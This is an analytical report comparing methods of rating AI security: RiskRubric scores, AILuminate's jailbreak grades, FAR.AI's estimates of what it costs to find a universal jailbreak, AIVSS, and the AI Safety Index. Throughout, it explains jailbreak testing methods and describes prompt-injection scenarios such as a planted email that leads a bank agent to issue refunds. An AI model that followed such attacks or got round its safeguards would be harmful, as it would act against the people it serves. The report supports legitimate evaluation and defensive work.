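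The first scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and 54% of the models got an A or a B, according to Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025). Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, suggests that buyers set a minimum total, such as 75. But a weighted average can hide a serious weakness. A model with 90 on five pillars and 30 on security would get

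$$0.75 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 30 = 75$$

and pass. A bank worried about prompt injection should set a separate minimum for security.

### Several scanners and a confidence index

*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version of RiskRubric that will rate AI agents and the servers that connect them to tools, as well as models. It replaces the reputation pillar with one for excessive agency, which tests whether a system stays within its assigned role, and changes the weights of the other pillars. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), scores will depend on how harmful each attack would be, how likely it is and how often it succeeds in tests. The alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) set the launch for the third quarter of 2026, but no launch announcement had appeared by early December.

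The biggest change is that several organisations will run their own scanners under the Alliance's rules, starting with Deloitte Italy and the security companies PointGuard and Tumeryk. Using several scanners should help because the designers of any one scanner may overlook a whole type of attack. Each scanner must implement the tests for at least one type of system, keep its raw results for auditors and state which version of the method it uses. Its scores must also be stable "within reasonable bounds" when it tests the same system again.

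The stability rule is a good idea, but Catteddu doesn't put a number on "reasonable". If a model scores 77 on one run and 73 on the next, most people would call that stable, yet the model meets the bank's minimum of 75 only once. The rule also compares each scanner only with itself, so one scanner could give a model 65 every time and another 85, and both would qualify.

The new confidence index has a similar gap. It depends on how many scanners contributed to a score, so scores of 60, 75 and 90 from three scanners would get the same confidence rating as scores of 74, 75 and 76. If the Alliance publishes each scanner's score, readers can see how much the scanners disagree and calculate an intraclass correlation, which they can't do with the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index.

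The scanners' operators also have commercial interests. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for version 2. Tumeryk also offers companies an assessment service based on RiskRubric, according to a press release in CIO Influence. Scanner operators must disclose when they score their own products or an affiliate's, but the rule as Catteddu describes it doesn't mention paying customers. The bank should ask whether its model's developer is a paying customer of any of the scanner operators.

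The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't appear to have published figures on how much scores vary between runs, though it may well have the data. Sima describes monthly updates, while the Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring. Even monthly scores for unchanged models would give a useful estimate of that variation.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons is a non-profit association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI computing. Volunteers from companies and universities lead the design of its tests, and contractors handle much of the business side. Its working groups are open to anyone. Contributors to its jailbreak test include staff from Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Amazon, so companies with a stake in the results help to write the test.

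*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft version 0.5 of that test. It starts with 1,200 prompts on 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. The model first answers the prompts as written. Software then rewrites every prompt using each of a set of known jailbreak tactics, and the model answers those versions too. A language model judges whether each response breaks the rules. The resilience gap is the fall in the share of acceptable responses between the original prompts and the rewritten ones.

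MLCommons ran the draft on 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download, but did not name them. On average, 79.9% of responses were acceptable without an attack and 60.1% under attack. The attacks lowered the grades of 35 models, six of them by two grades.

The gap is a poor way to rank models, because a model that already behaves badly has less room to get worse. The same problem appears when comparing kinds of harm, where prompts about sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of acceptable responses under attack, 52.9%.

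The grades are a better guide. Every grade except the top one depends on how often a model breaks the rules compared with a reference system, a fairly small open-weight model that performs well. The last column of the table comes from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

| Grade | Compared with the reference system | Responses that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed standard | 0.1% or less |
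| Very Good | Less than half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |

These boundaries imply that the reference system broke the rules in about 15.4% of its responses. No model scored above Good under attack, so every model broke the rules at least 7.7% of the time by the judge's count. A model graded Good is competitive with others of its time, but it could still give a forbidden answer to one attack in five.

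A model can also get a Good grade even if one attack always works on it, because the score gives every tactic equal weight. Suppose a test uses ten tactics, and one works on every prompt while the others never work. The model breaks the rules in 10% of its responses and gets a Good, but an attacker who uses that one tactic succeeds every time. Tactics did vary this much in a smaller test on models that accept images, where one tactic always worked on one model and never on another. Goel and colleagues warn that the results depend critically on the choice of tactics. They also state that the grades don't measure risk, since an attacker needs only one success.

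The judge is another weakness, because on a labelled test set it missed 17.1% of the responses that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If those rates held in the main test, correcting for them would lower the average failure rate under attack from 39.9% to about 19%. The same correction would make the failure rate without an attack negative, so the judge's error rates must be different for responses given without an attack. Part of the 19.8-point gap may therefore come from the judge rather than the models.

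Goel and colleagues accept that this judge isn't accurate enough for a final version. They argue that the grades compensate for some of the noise because the same judge also scores the reference system. That works only if the judge makes similar mistakes on every model. They also report that its verdicts are stable across repeated runs, but give no figure.

The draft uses public prompts, which developers could train their models on, whereas the official version of AILuminate's ordinary safety test uses 12,000 private prompts per language. The draft also leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's replies. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in early 2026, but its website still listed the 0.5 draft in June.

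### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI tested safeguards against people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. This standard is stricter than counting a single success because it requires a method that an attacker can reuse.

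The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Software can combine these in more than 100 million ways, so they tested a random sample of 1,000 combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. To save money, they tested each combination in three stages:

1. They tried it on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four.
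2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required success on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining ones on all 72 requests in the domain and required success on at least 54.

They also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. At least one of the ten replies counted as a success for 15 of the 360 requests to Grok 4.5, one request each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5. Repetition alone therefore explains very little of the jailbreaks' success.

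| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it had spent on the random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These attacks cost only about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

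An attacker who needs just one jailbreak can stop at the first, so Timm and colleagues also calculated a second estimate for each domain. It assumes that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests it on 95 more if at least half succeed. The total of 103 is enough to be fairly confident that the jailbreak really is universal. In simplified form, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times (8 + 95s) \times N \times R$$

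where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the first check, $N$ is the average number of combinations the attacker has to try, and $R$ is an adjustment for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, one in 100 is universal, and there are no near-duplicates, so that $R$ is 1. The cost is then 0.05 × 17.5 × 100 = $87.50. Without the first check, the attacker would spend 0.05 × 103 × 100 = $515.

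The adjustment $R$ raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. This is debatable, because if ten combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker who picks at random has the same chance of finding one whether or not the ten are alike.

The two methods can give very different estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24 by the first method and $206 by the second. The models stayed in the same order whichever settings the researchers chose for the second method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

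The $14,000 is a statistical bound because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work is probably below 0.3%. An attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average, though at exactly 0.3% they would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100. The technical report gives the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain where no universal jailbreak was found, so the bound can't be used to rank Claude against GPT.

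A dollar cost is easier to interpret than a grade because readers can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. A thief wouldn't spend $14,000 to steal one $200 refund, but might to steal a hundred of them. The comparison is less useful for terrorists, who aren't trying to make a profit. The cost also applies only to whoever finds the jailbreak first, since anyone they share it with gets it for free.

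### How far to trust the leaderboard

FAR.AI used automated checks for whether each response complied, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful details on a list. A response had to pass all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses, and the automated verdicts matched theirs on 89%. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80.

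The judge rarely raised false alarms (2.3%) but missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, one that worked on every request would appear to work on only about 76% of them, barely above the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The real standard may therefore be much stricter than 75%, and the leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

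The biology results are the most doubtful. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models in the table, but the judge missed a third of real successes in biology, so even a perfect jailbreak might score only 67% and fail to count. Strong filters are one likely reason that none was found, since developers' systems blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model replied. The judge also probably misses fewer of the detailed answers that the best jailbreaks produce. It did record universal jailbreaks for explosives, where it missed 27% of real successes overall. Still, the bank shouldn't conclude from these results that Grok is as secure as Claude on biology.

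Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. Their evidence on how often the judge misses real successes covers only Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3. They also checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a real success, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown. Still, a difference in miss rates seems unlikely to explain a result of 385 against 0.

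Some evidence suggests that the results don't depend on how FAR.AI chose its attacks. For Grok and Gemini, the ranking of the ten pairings of model and domain was nearly the same with random combinations as with expert ones (the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). But both sets used the same building blocks, requests and judge, so another team with its own toolkit might get different results.

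FAR.AI paid for the attempts itself, but it also tests models for developers. Readers would benefit if it disclosed, next to the rankings, any money it receives from the companies it ranks.

### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get it to help with these weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers have publicly described defences they already use that would meet the standard, so Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails it is less secure than it could readily be.

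A model that passes may still be insecure. The tests exclude attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The tests also exclude agents, so they show little about risks such as a planted email that makes an agent issue a refund. FAR.AI also did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct.

The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. An attacker with that expert's experience would need only one or two tries on average against Grok, so the $58 estimate is too high for a skilled attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, though too low for someone who first has to build one.

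### Do the ratings rank models alike?

No published study appears to have compared the three ratings, and their results are hard to match up. FAR.AI tested only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The AILuminate jailbreak draft covers only unnamed open-weight models, so the two have no models in common. RiskRubric covers both kinds, but the results that Hugging Face summarised are older than the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

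The AI Safety Index provides the closest thing to a check on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Its panel ranked the developers of the four models FAR.AI tested in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. FAR.AI's order is the same, except that the first two tie. The panel's evidence ended in June, before FAR.AI published its results, so the leaderboard didn't influence the grades. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random order of four companies would fit FAR.AI's results one time in 12, and the panel graded companies on much more than resistance to jailbreaks.

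RiskRubric and AILuminate seem to differ on whether safety and security go together. Hugging Face reports that models with strong security almost always score better on safety too. Goel and colleagues treat the two as separate because a system can be strong in one and not the other. Their definitions may explain the difference. RiskRubric tests safety with hostile prompts, so its safety and security scores partly measure the same thing. AILuminate measures safety with ordinary prompts and then adds attacks.

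A proper comparison would need at least a dozen models that two or more of the ratings had tested in the same version and at about the same time. MLCommons publishes grades for named models in its ordinary safety test, so a researcher could start by comparing those with RiskRubric's safety scores. Even if the rankings matched, the grades could mislead a buyer. RiskRubric gave more than half its models an A or B in 2025, while none of the 39 models AILuminate tested under attack got better than a Good. The two ratings differed in their standards as well as their models and tests, so a bank that required "at least a B" from one and "at least Good" from the other could be asking for very different levels of security.

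## Keeping a rating comparable over time

Suppose the bank's testers get refunds with 3% of their emails in March and 6% in September. With 400 emails each time, luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so something has probably changed, though not necessarily the agent.

### Four reasons why a score changes

When a rating changes, the system may have changed. A bank that rents its model can easily miss this, because the developer may update the model while the bank does nothing. The rubric or test may have changed, for instance if its owner published new weights or replaced old prompts. The raters or the judge may have changed, and the same people can change their minds, as many CVSS users did when they rescored flaws nine months later. Attackers may also have improved.

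An AI agent's rating should get worse when attackers improve, even if the agent hasn't changed. If thieves learn new tricks over the summer, a bank's unchanged agent becomes riskier, but that doesn't mean its engineers have become careless. By contrast, a new formula or a stricter panel changes the rating without changing the risk.

| Method | What most often distorts comparisons over time | Why |
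|---|---|---|
| Severity rubric | A new version of the rubric | One change to the formula moves every score |
| Expert panel | The raters | A few people with wide discretion decide the grades |
| Red team | The attackers | Testers learn new methods and get better software |
| Automated test | The prompts and the judge | Organisers replace old prompts, and a new judge counts differently |

### One system, two sets of weights

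Catteddu gives the weights for both versions of RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's score out of 100, so a reader can calculate what the same system would score under each. The pillar scores in this example are invented.

| Pillar | Score | Old weight | Points | New weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 60 | 15% | 9.0 | 16% | 9.6 |
| Reliability | 80 | 20% | 16.0 | 16% | 12.8 |
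| Security | 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 20% | 10.0 |
| Privacy | 80 | 20% | 16.0 | 16% | 12.8 |
| Safety | 70 | 15% | 10.5 | 16% | 11.2 |
| Reputation | 95 | 5% | 4.75 | none | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 40 | none | 0 | 16% | 6.4 |
| **Total** | | | **68.8** | | **62.8** |

The system loses six points without changing. A bank that requires a score of at least 65 would accept it under the first version and reject it under the second. The ranking can change too. A rival that scored 65 on every pillar would get 65 under both versions, so it would rank below this system under the first and above it under the second.

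To find the cause of the drop, the bank can compare the two versions on the five pillars they share. Those pillars contribute 64.0 of a possible 95 points (67.4%) under the old weights and 56.4 of a possible 84 (67.1%) under the new ones. Almost the whole drop therefore comes from replacing the reputation pillar, which scored well, with the excessive agency pillar, which scored poorly and has about three times the weight.

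The new total may well be the better guide for a bank whose agent can pay out money. Catteddu also gives a good reason for dropping reputation, which is that it mixed up the vendor's record with the model's behaviour. If the new total is the better guide, 68.8 was too generous and the drop to 62.8 corrects it. The actual scores may differ from this calculation because the Alliance also plans to adjust the scoring for each type of system.

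### AIVSS from version 0.5 to version 0.8

In version 0.5 of AIVSS, OWASP said that it would update the scoring system regularly and that it aimed to publish version 1.0 soon. Instead, it released version 0.8 in March 2026, which replaced the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum with a formula that adds to the CVSS score.

The table applies both formulas to the same answers, with the usual multiplier of 0.97 and no credit for safeguards.

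| Flaw | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund flaw, lenient analyst | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Refund flaw, strict analyst | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| The same flaw in software with no agent powers | 5.3 | 0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| OWASP's tool misuse example | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| OWASP's goal manipulation example | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

The new score is higher in every row. Writing $C$ for the CVSS score and $F$ for the factor sum, the difference between the two versions is

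$$0.515C + 0.485F - 0.097CF$$

This is never negative when $C$ and $F$ are between 0 and 10. A bank that switched to version 0.8 without claiming credit for safeguards would therefore see all its scores rise, even if it had made its agents safer in the meantime.

The new formula fixes a fault in the old one, which cut a CVSS score from 5.3 to 2.6 only because the software had no agent powers. It also changes the order of risks. Version 0.5 ranked OWASP's ten main risks by score, with access control violations second and supply chain risk eighth, but those two tie at 9.7 in the version 0.8 examples.

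The bank can store the CVSS answers and the ten factor scores with each total. It can then recalculate old scores whenever OWASP changes the formula, as long as the questions stay the same.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel grades AI companies, has changed its indicators, companies and reviewers with each new edition. The first edition was *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) followed in July 2025, and *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) in December. The July 2026 edition appears to be the latest.

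| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | New reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 1 |

The number of indicators in the July 2025 edition is uncertain, because the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34 but the full report lists 33. Four people have served on every panel: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

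| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
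| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |

The first two columns show five of the six companies improving in early 2025, but this may partly reflect changes in how the institute rated them. It cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and replaced a domain called "Transparency & Communication" with one called "Information Sharing". Anthropic's grade there went from D+ to A-, OpenAI's from D- to B, and Google DeepMind's from D to B. All three companies are unlikely to have become so much more open in seven months. That domain accounts for about half of OpenAI's overall rise and most of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's average over the other five domains fell.

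In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores. For the next edition, in December, it gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation and added two reviewers, one based in Beijing. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and Z.ai's by 0.50, while the five Western companies' scores rose by 0.11 on average. DeepSeek went from an F to a C- for information sharing even though it had answered neither of that year's surveys. The December grades may have been fairer, but much of the increase in the Chinese companies' scores probably came from what the reviewers had learned about China.

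DeepSeek then lost most of that gain in July 2026, although reviewers still had the briefing. By then the Future of Life Institute was noting that the grades of Chinese companies without a published safety framework largely reflected Chinese regulation. Reviewers may have become less willing to credit a company for obeying the law.

The institute also moved its indicator on AI regulation lobbying out of the governance category. In July 2025, it was one of five governance indicators, and reviewers gave it significant weight. They praised Anthropic, and the chief executive of xAI, for supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. By December, a similar indicator was one of ten under information sharing. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- and xAI's from C- to D. The grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose, although the December edition urged both companies to lobby less against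 state laws. The move probably explains part of these changes, but Google DeepMind had also disclosed details of its whistleblowing policy, and reviewers saw some merit in OpenAI's new corporate structure.

### Changes that probably came from the companies

The last two editions are the easiest to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, both in the current harms domain. Six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel.

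Meta's rise from 1.10 to 1.32 appears to reflect a real improvement. It answered the 2026 survey after answering neither survey in 2025, and it published a more detailed safety framework. Its overall score rose even though its grade for current harms fell after the institute added an indicator for major safety incidents. xAI did worse. It answered both surveys in 2025 but not the one in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D on the same ten indicators. If the panel had simply become stricter or more lenient, the two companies would probably not have moved in opposite directions.

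The fall in grades for risk assessment is harder to interpret. The six indicators stayed the same, but of the eight companies graded in both editions, six got lower grades and only Meta got a higher one. When most grades move together, a change in how reviewers grade is an obvious possible cause. The grading scale may also have become harder to satisfy without any change in its wording, because an A requires state-of-the-art testing, and the state of the art advances. On the other hand, reviewers had a concrete complaint that no company had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm.

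The smallest changes in a rating are not meaningful. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the institute marked this with a downward arrow. One reviewer changing one B to a C could cause a drop of that size.

A steady overall score can also hide changes. Anthropic's overall score has stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 since July 2025, but its risk assessment grade rose from C+ to B and then fell back to C+. The 2026 edition raised its safety frameworks grade to B- and also criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause.

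### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A similar problem affects an index that measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes its third edition since 2023, for which the researchers adjusted how they choose indicators, select companies, and gather information. A company's new score therefore can't be compared directly with its old one unless someone rescores the old disclosures under the new method.

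The last step also complicates comparisons, since a company may disclose more because the researchers asked it to. That is a real improvement, and presumably one aim of the index, but a company that joins in a later edition has had fewer chances to benefit from being asked.

### When a public scorer can't keep up

Comparison over time also depends on having the staff to keep scoring. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) abruptly slowed its analysis of new flaws in February 2024, and soon had a backlog of thousands.

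A scorer with too few staff to score every flaw has a few options, all of which affect the series of scores. It can leave some flaws unscored, but careless readers may mistake a blank for a low score. It can score only the most urgent flaws, such as those attackers already exploit. This is sensible, but the average severity of the scored flaws may then rise even if software is no more dangerous than before.

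A public vulnerability database can also rely on scores from software makers and other organisations, which Zhang, Massacci and Zhang found often differ from those of the National Vulnerability Database. If a database switched to these scores and average severity fell, the average alone would not show whether software had become safer or the new scorers were more lenient. A public database should therefore record who produced each score, and anyone studying trends should analyse each scorer's ratings separately.

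### Testing the old agent again

The bank can find out why its success rate doubled if it has kept a working copy of the March agent and the March emails. In September it runs both versions of the agent on both sets of emails and has one judge assess all the replies. The results might look like this:

| | March emails | September emails |
|---|---|---|
| **March agent** | 3% | 12% |
| **September agent** | 1% | 6% |

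The September agent does better than the March agent on both sets of emails, so the agent has improved. The rate the bank would originally have reported rose from 3% to 6% because the September emails are much stronger attacks.

Using both sets matters because testers adapt their attacks to the agent they are testing, which biases each set against that agent. The March emails therefore make the newer agent look good, and the September emails make it look bad. If the same agent does better on both sets, the bank can be fairly confident in the result.

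The bank can check a new judge with even less effort by having it relabel the saved replies from March. If the old judge labelled 3% of them as successes and the new one labels 5%, the bank should use 5% as its starting point.

Sometimes the developer has withdrawn the model, so the old agent is no longer available. The bank can still send the March emails to the new agent, but if the new agent does better on them, the engineers may have fixed only those particular weaknesses.

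The same approach works for rubrics. When a new version appears, analysts can score 30 old flaws under both versions and publish both sets of scores for a while. Readers can then see how much of any change in scores comes from the new rubric.

### Anchor cases for a panel

Since an expert panel can't rerun a test, it can regrade old evidence to check whether its standards have changed. The organiser mixes a few files from earlier years, called anchor cases, with the new ones. If last year's panel gave these files an average of 2.6 and this year's gives them 2.3, the panel has become stricter by about 0.3. Suppose the bank's agent scored 2.3 last year and 2.1 this year. Adjusted for the stricter panel, this year's score would be 2.4, a slight improvement.

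Poor anchors make the adjustment unreliable. With only two or three files, one reviewer's change of mind could produce most of the 0.3. Reviewers may also recognise an old file and remember their grade, or give a company a lower grade because they know what it did later. Removing names and dates helps, but it would hardly disguise a company as well known as OpenAI, so files on invented companies would be safer.

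For its next edition, the Future of Life Institute could ask reviewers to regrade some companies on the December 2025 evidence. Regrading even two could help readers start to tell whether risk assessment grades fell because of changes in the companies or in the panel.

### Freezing the judge and hiding the test

When a language model is the judge, the bank should keep the model's version, instructions and settings fixed between tests. A model that the bank can download and store is safer than one the developer may update or withdraw. Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the agent's style changes, so a person should label a fresh sample of the agent's replies in each round.

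The test emails also need protection. If the bank's engineers can see them, they may fix those 400 emails and leave the underlying weakness alone. Having a separate team keep the emails prevents that. The model's developer could still see them, because every test on a rented model sends the text through the developer's servers. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing a service that promises not to train on its data and by replacing some of the emails each time.

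### Fixed tests go stale, and new ones break the series

A fixed test allows comparisons over time but gradually becomes less useful. Engineers learn what is in it, its prompts end up in training data, and thieves move on to other tricks. The score may improve every year while customers lose as much money as before. An updated test can cover the new tricks, but its results are no longer comparable with the old ones.

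The Future of Life Institute had to make this choice in December 2025. Two of its indicators came from one-off tests of how well models resist attacks, and the institute had no way to repeat them on new models. It replaced them with a set of continuing tests from the Center for AI Safety, which ran them on the latest models. This makes later comparisons easier, but the new results can't be compared directly with those in the July edition. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C- between the two editions, and readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the new tests. The institute kept its survey questions the same so that it could track changes in the answers.

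One compromise is to replace the test gradually. The bank could keep 300 of its 400 emails each time and write 100 new ones, then measure the change since the last round on the shared 300. Government statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation, because what people buy changes from year to year. They compare prices for the same goods over short periods and link the results. Errors accumulate with each link, however, so a comparison across ten rounds is much less certain than one across two.

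The bank should also report results for the old and new emails separately. If the success rate falls on the old ones but not on the new ones, its engineers may have only fixed how the system handles the old emails, leaving the underlying problem in place.

### Retests and expiry dates

Scheduled retests show whether a change made the agent better or worse, and how much the rating varies when the agent hasn't changed. If an unchanged agent gets 3%, 5% and 2% in three consecutive weeks, the bank shouldn't take a later fall from 4% to 3% as evidence of improvement.

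Each result should have a version record that lists the rubric or test set, the judge or raters, the date, and the agent details that testers already log. If two records differ in only one item, that item is the most likely explanation for a large change in the score. The bank learns little about the cause when five items differ.

Ratings should also expire, because AI systems change quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index on 8 November. It warned readers that the edition didn't cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which were new models from four of the eight companies it rated.

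The bank could let each rating of its agent stand for 90 days, or until someone changes the model, instructions or tools, whichever comes first. It should also retest as soon as the fraud team sees a new kind of attack. The 90-day limit is a guess, and the bank should shorten it if scheduled retests keep giving unexpected results.

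## What each method costs and how to combine them

If the bank lets its rating expire after 90 days, it has to pay for a new one four times a year. Repeating a rating usually costs much less than producing the first one, but published prices rarely separate the two.

### What the published prices cover

Scoring a flaw against a rubric is quick. The CVSS users in the study by Wunder and colleagues took about five minutes per flaw, and an earlier experiment, *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), allowed 90 minutes for sixteen flaws. But Wunder and colleagues also report that ten people take part in an assessment on average. If each spends five minutes, one score takes 50 minutes of staff time.

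The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2026) found in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* that NIST, the US standards institute, spent about $200,000 on at least 21,000 tasks that duplicated another agency's work on software flaws, or roughly $9.50 per task. The tasks included severity scoring but also other jobs, such as finding references, and the figure leaves out overheads. Training adds to the cost, since NIST hired a new contractor in May 2024 and didn't have a fully trained team until November. Nobody appears to have published how long an AIVSS score takes.

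The fees and hours of the AI Safety Index's reviewers don't appear to be public. The closest figures are loose estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) for outside audits of leading AI developers. The most basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the next level $1 million or more, and audits with continuous access several million dollars a year. A panel that reads a folder about one support agent should cost far less.

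The seven red-teaming specialists who attacked a simulated bank for 144 hours cost about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. Public contests can be much cheaper per attempt. In the contest described in *APort Vault* (2026), people tried to talk a live payment agent into sending money to forbidden recipients. The organisers offered $6,500 in prizes and collected 4,371 attacks. Nobody won the $5,000 top prize, so they paid out at most $1,500, or 34 cents per attack. Gray Swan's two larger competitions offered 10 to 15 cents in prizes per attempt. These contest figures exclude the cost of the staff who built and ran them.

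Sponsors can also share the cost of a contest. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's prompt injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and several AI developers are now co-sponsoring a larger one. A single bank probably couldn't attract as many attackers as these contests do, but a group of banks might.

Automated tests cost the least per attempt. *AgentDojo* (2024) reports a cost of about $35 for 629 security tests on GPT-4o, or 6 cents each. *Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates $50 to $500 per agent for about 1,000 longer tests. Those estimates may be too low, because multiplying the paper's token counts by its listed prices gives about $1,050 for the most expensive agent. An automated attacker that improves its own methods costs more. One five-day search in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for hardware.

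The price of a single run also understates the cost of a study. In *ORBIT* (2026), a typical run of 50 coding tests cost $40.76, but the whole project cost $7,973.81, including runs left out of the paper. Staff time is usually an additional cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, reports costs that exclude infrastructure and the hours analysts spent reviewing results.

### Setting up, adding a system and repeating

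| Method | Setting up | Each further system | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Writing examples and training analysts | Minutes per flaw, plus time to gather evidence | Only the answers that may have changed |
| Expert panel | Finding experts and checking their interests | A new folder, which every expert must read | Nearly the full price if the evidence is new |
| Human red team | A threat model and a safe copy of the system | Nearly the full price | Nearly the full price for a new search |
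| Automated tests | Test accounts, prompts and a checked judge | Mostly computing, plus a check of the judge | Mostly computing |

Panels and human red teams mainly use experts' time, and repeating them takes almost as much of it as the first round. The bank can reduce the time needed for red-teaming by saving every attack that works and having software replay them, so that people only have to search for new ones.

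### The three methods compared

The table treats automated attacks as a form of red-teaming.

| | Validity | Agreement | Cost | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubric** | Fair for known weaknesses, but it misses anything nobody listed | Fair on narrow yes-or-no questions, poor on broad terms | Low, at minutes per flaw | Fair, because analysts can recalculate old scores but also change their minds |
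| **Expert panel** | Potentially good on new risks, but outcomes to check it against are rare | Often poor, because experts value different things | High, because every expert reads everything | Poor without anchor cases, because members and standards change |
| **Red-teaming** | Good for attacks the team tries, weak for the rest | Probably good on known targets, unknown for surprises | Low for software, high for specialists | Good for saved attacks, poor for people, who keep learning |

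The validity column matters most but has the least evidence behind it. Hardly anyone has checked whether systems with better ratings go on to cause less harm.

### Matching the method to the decision

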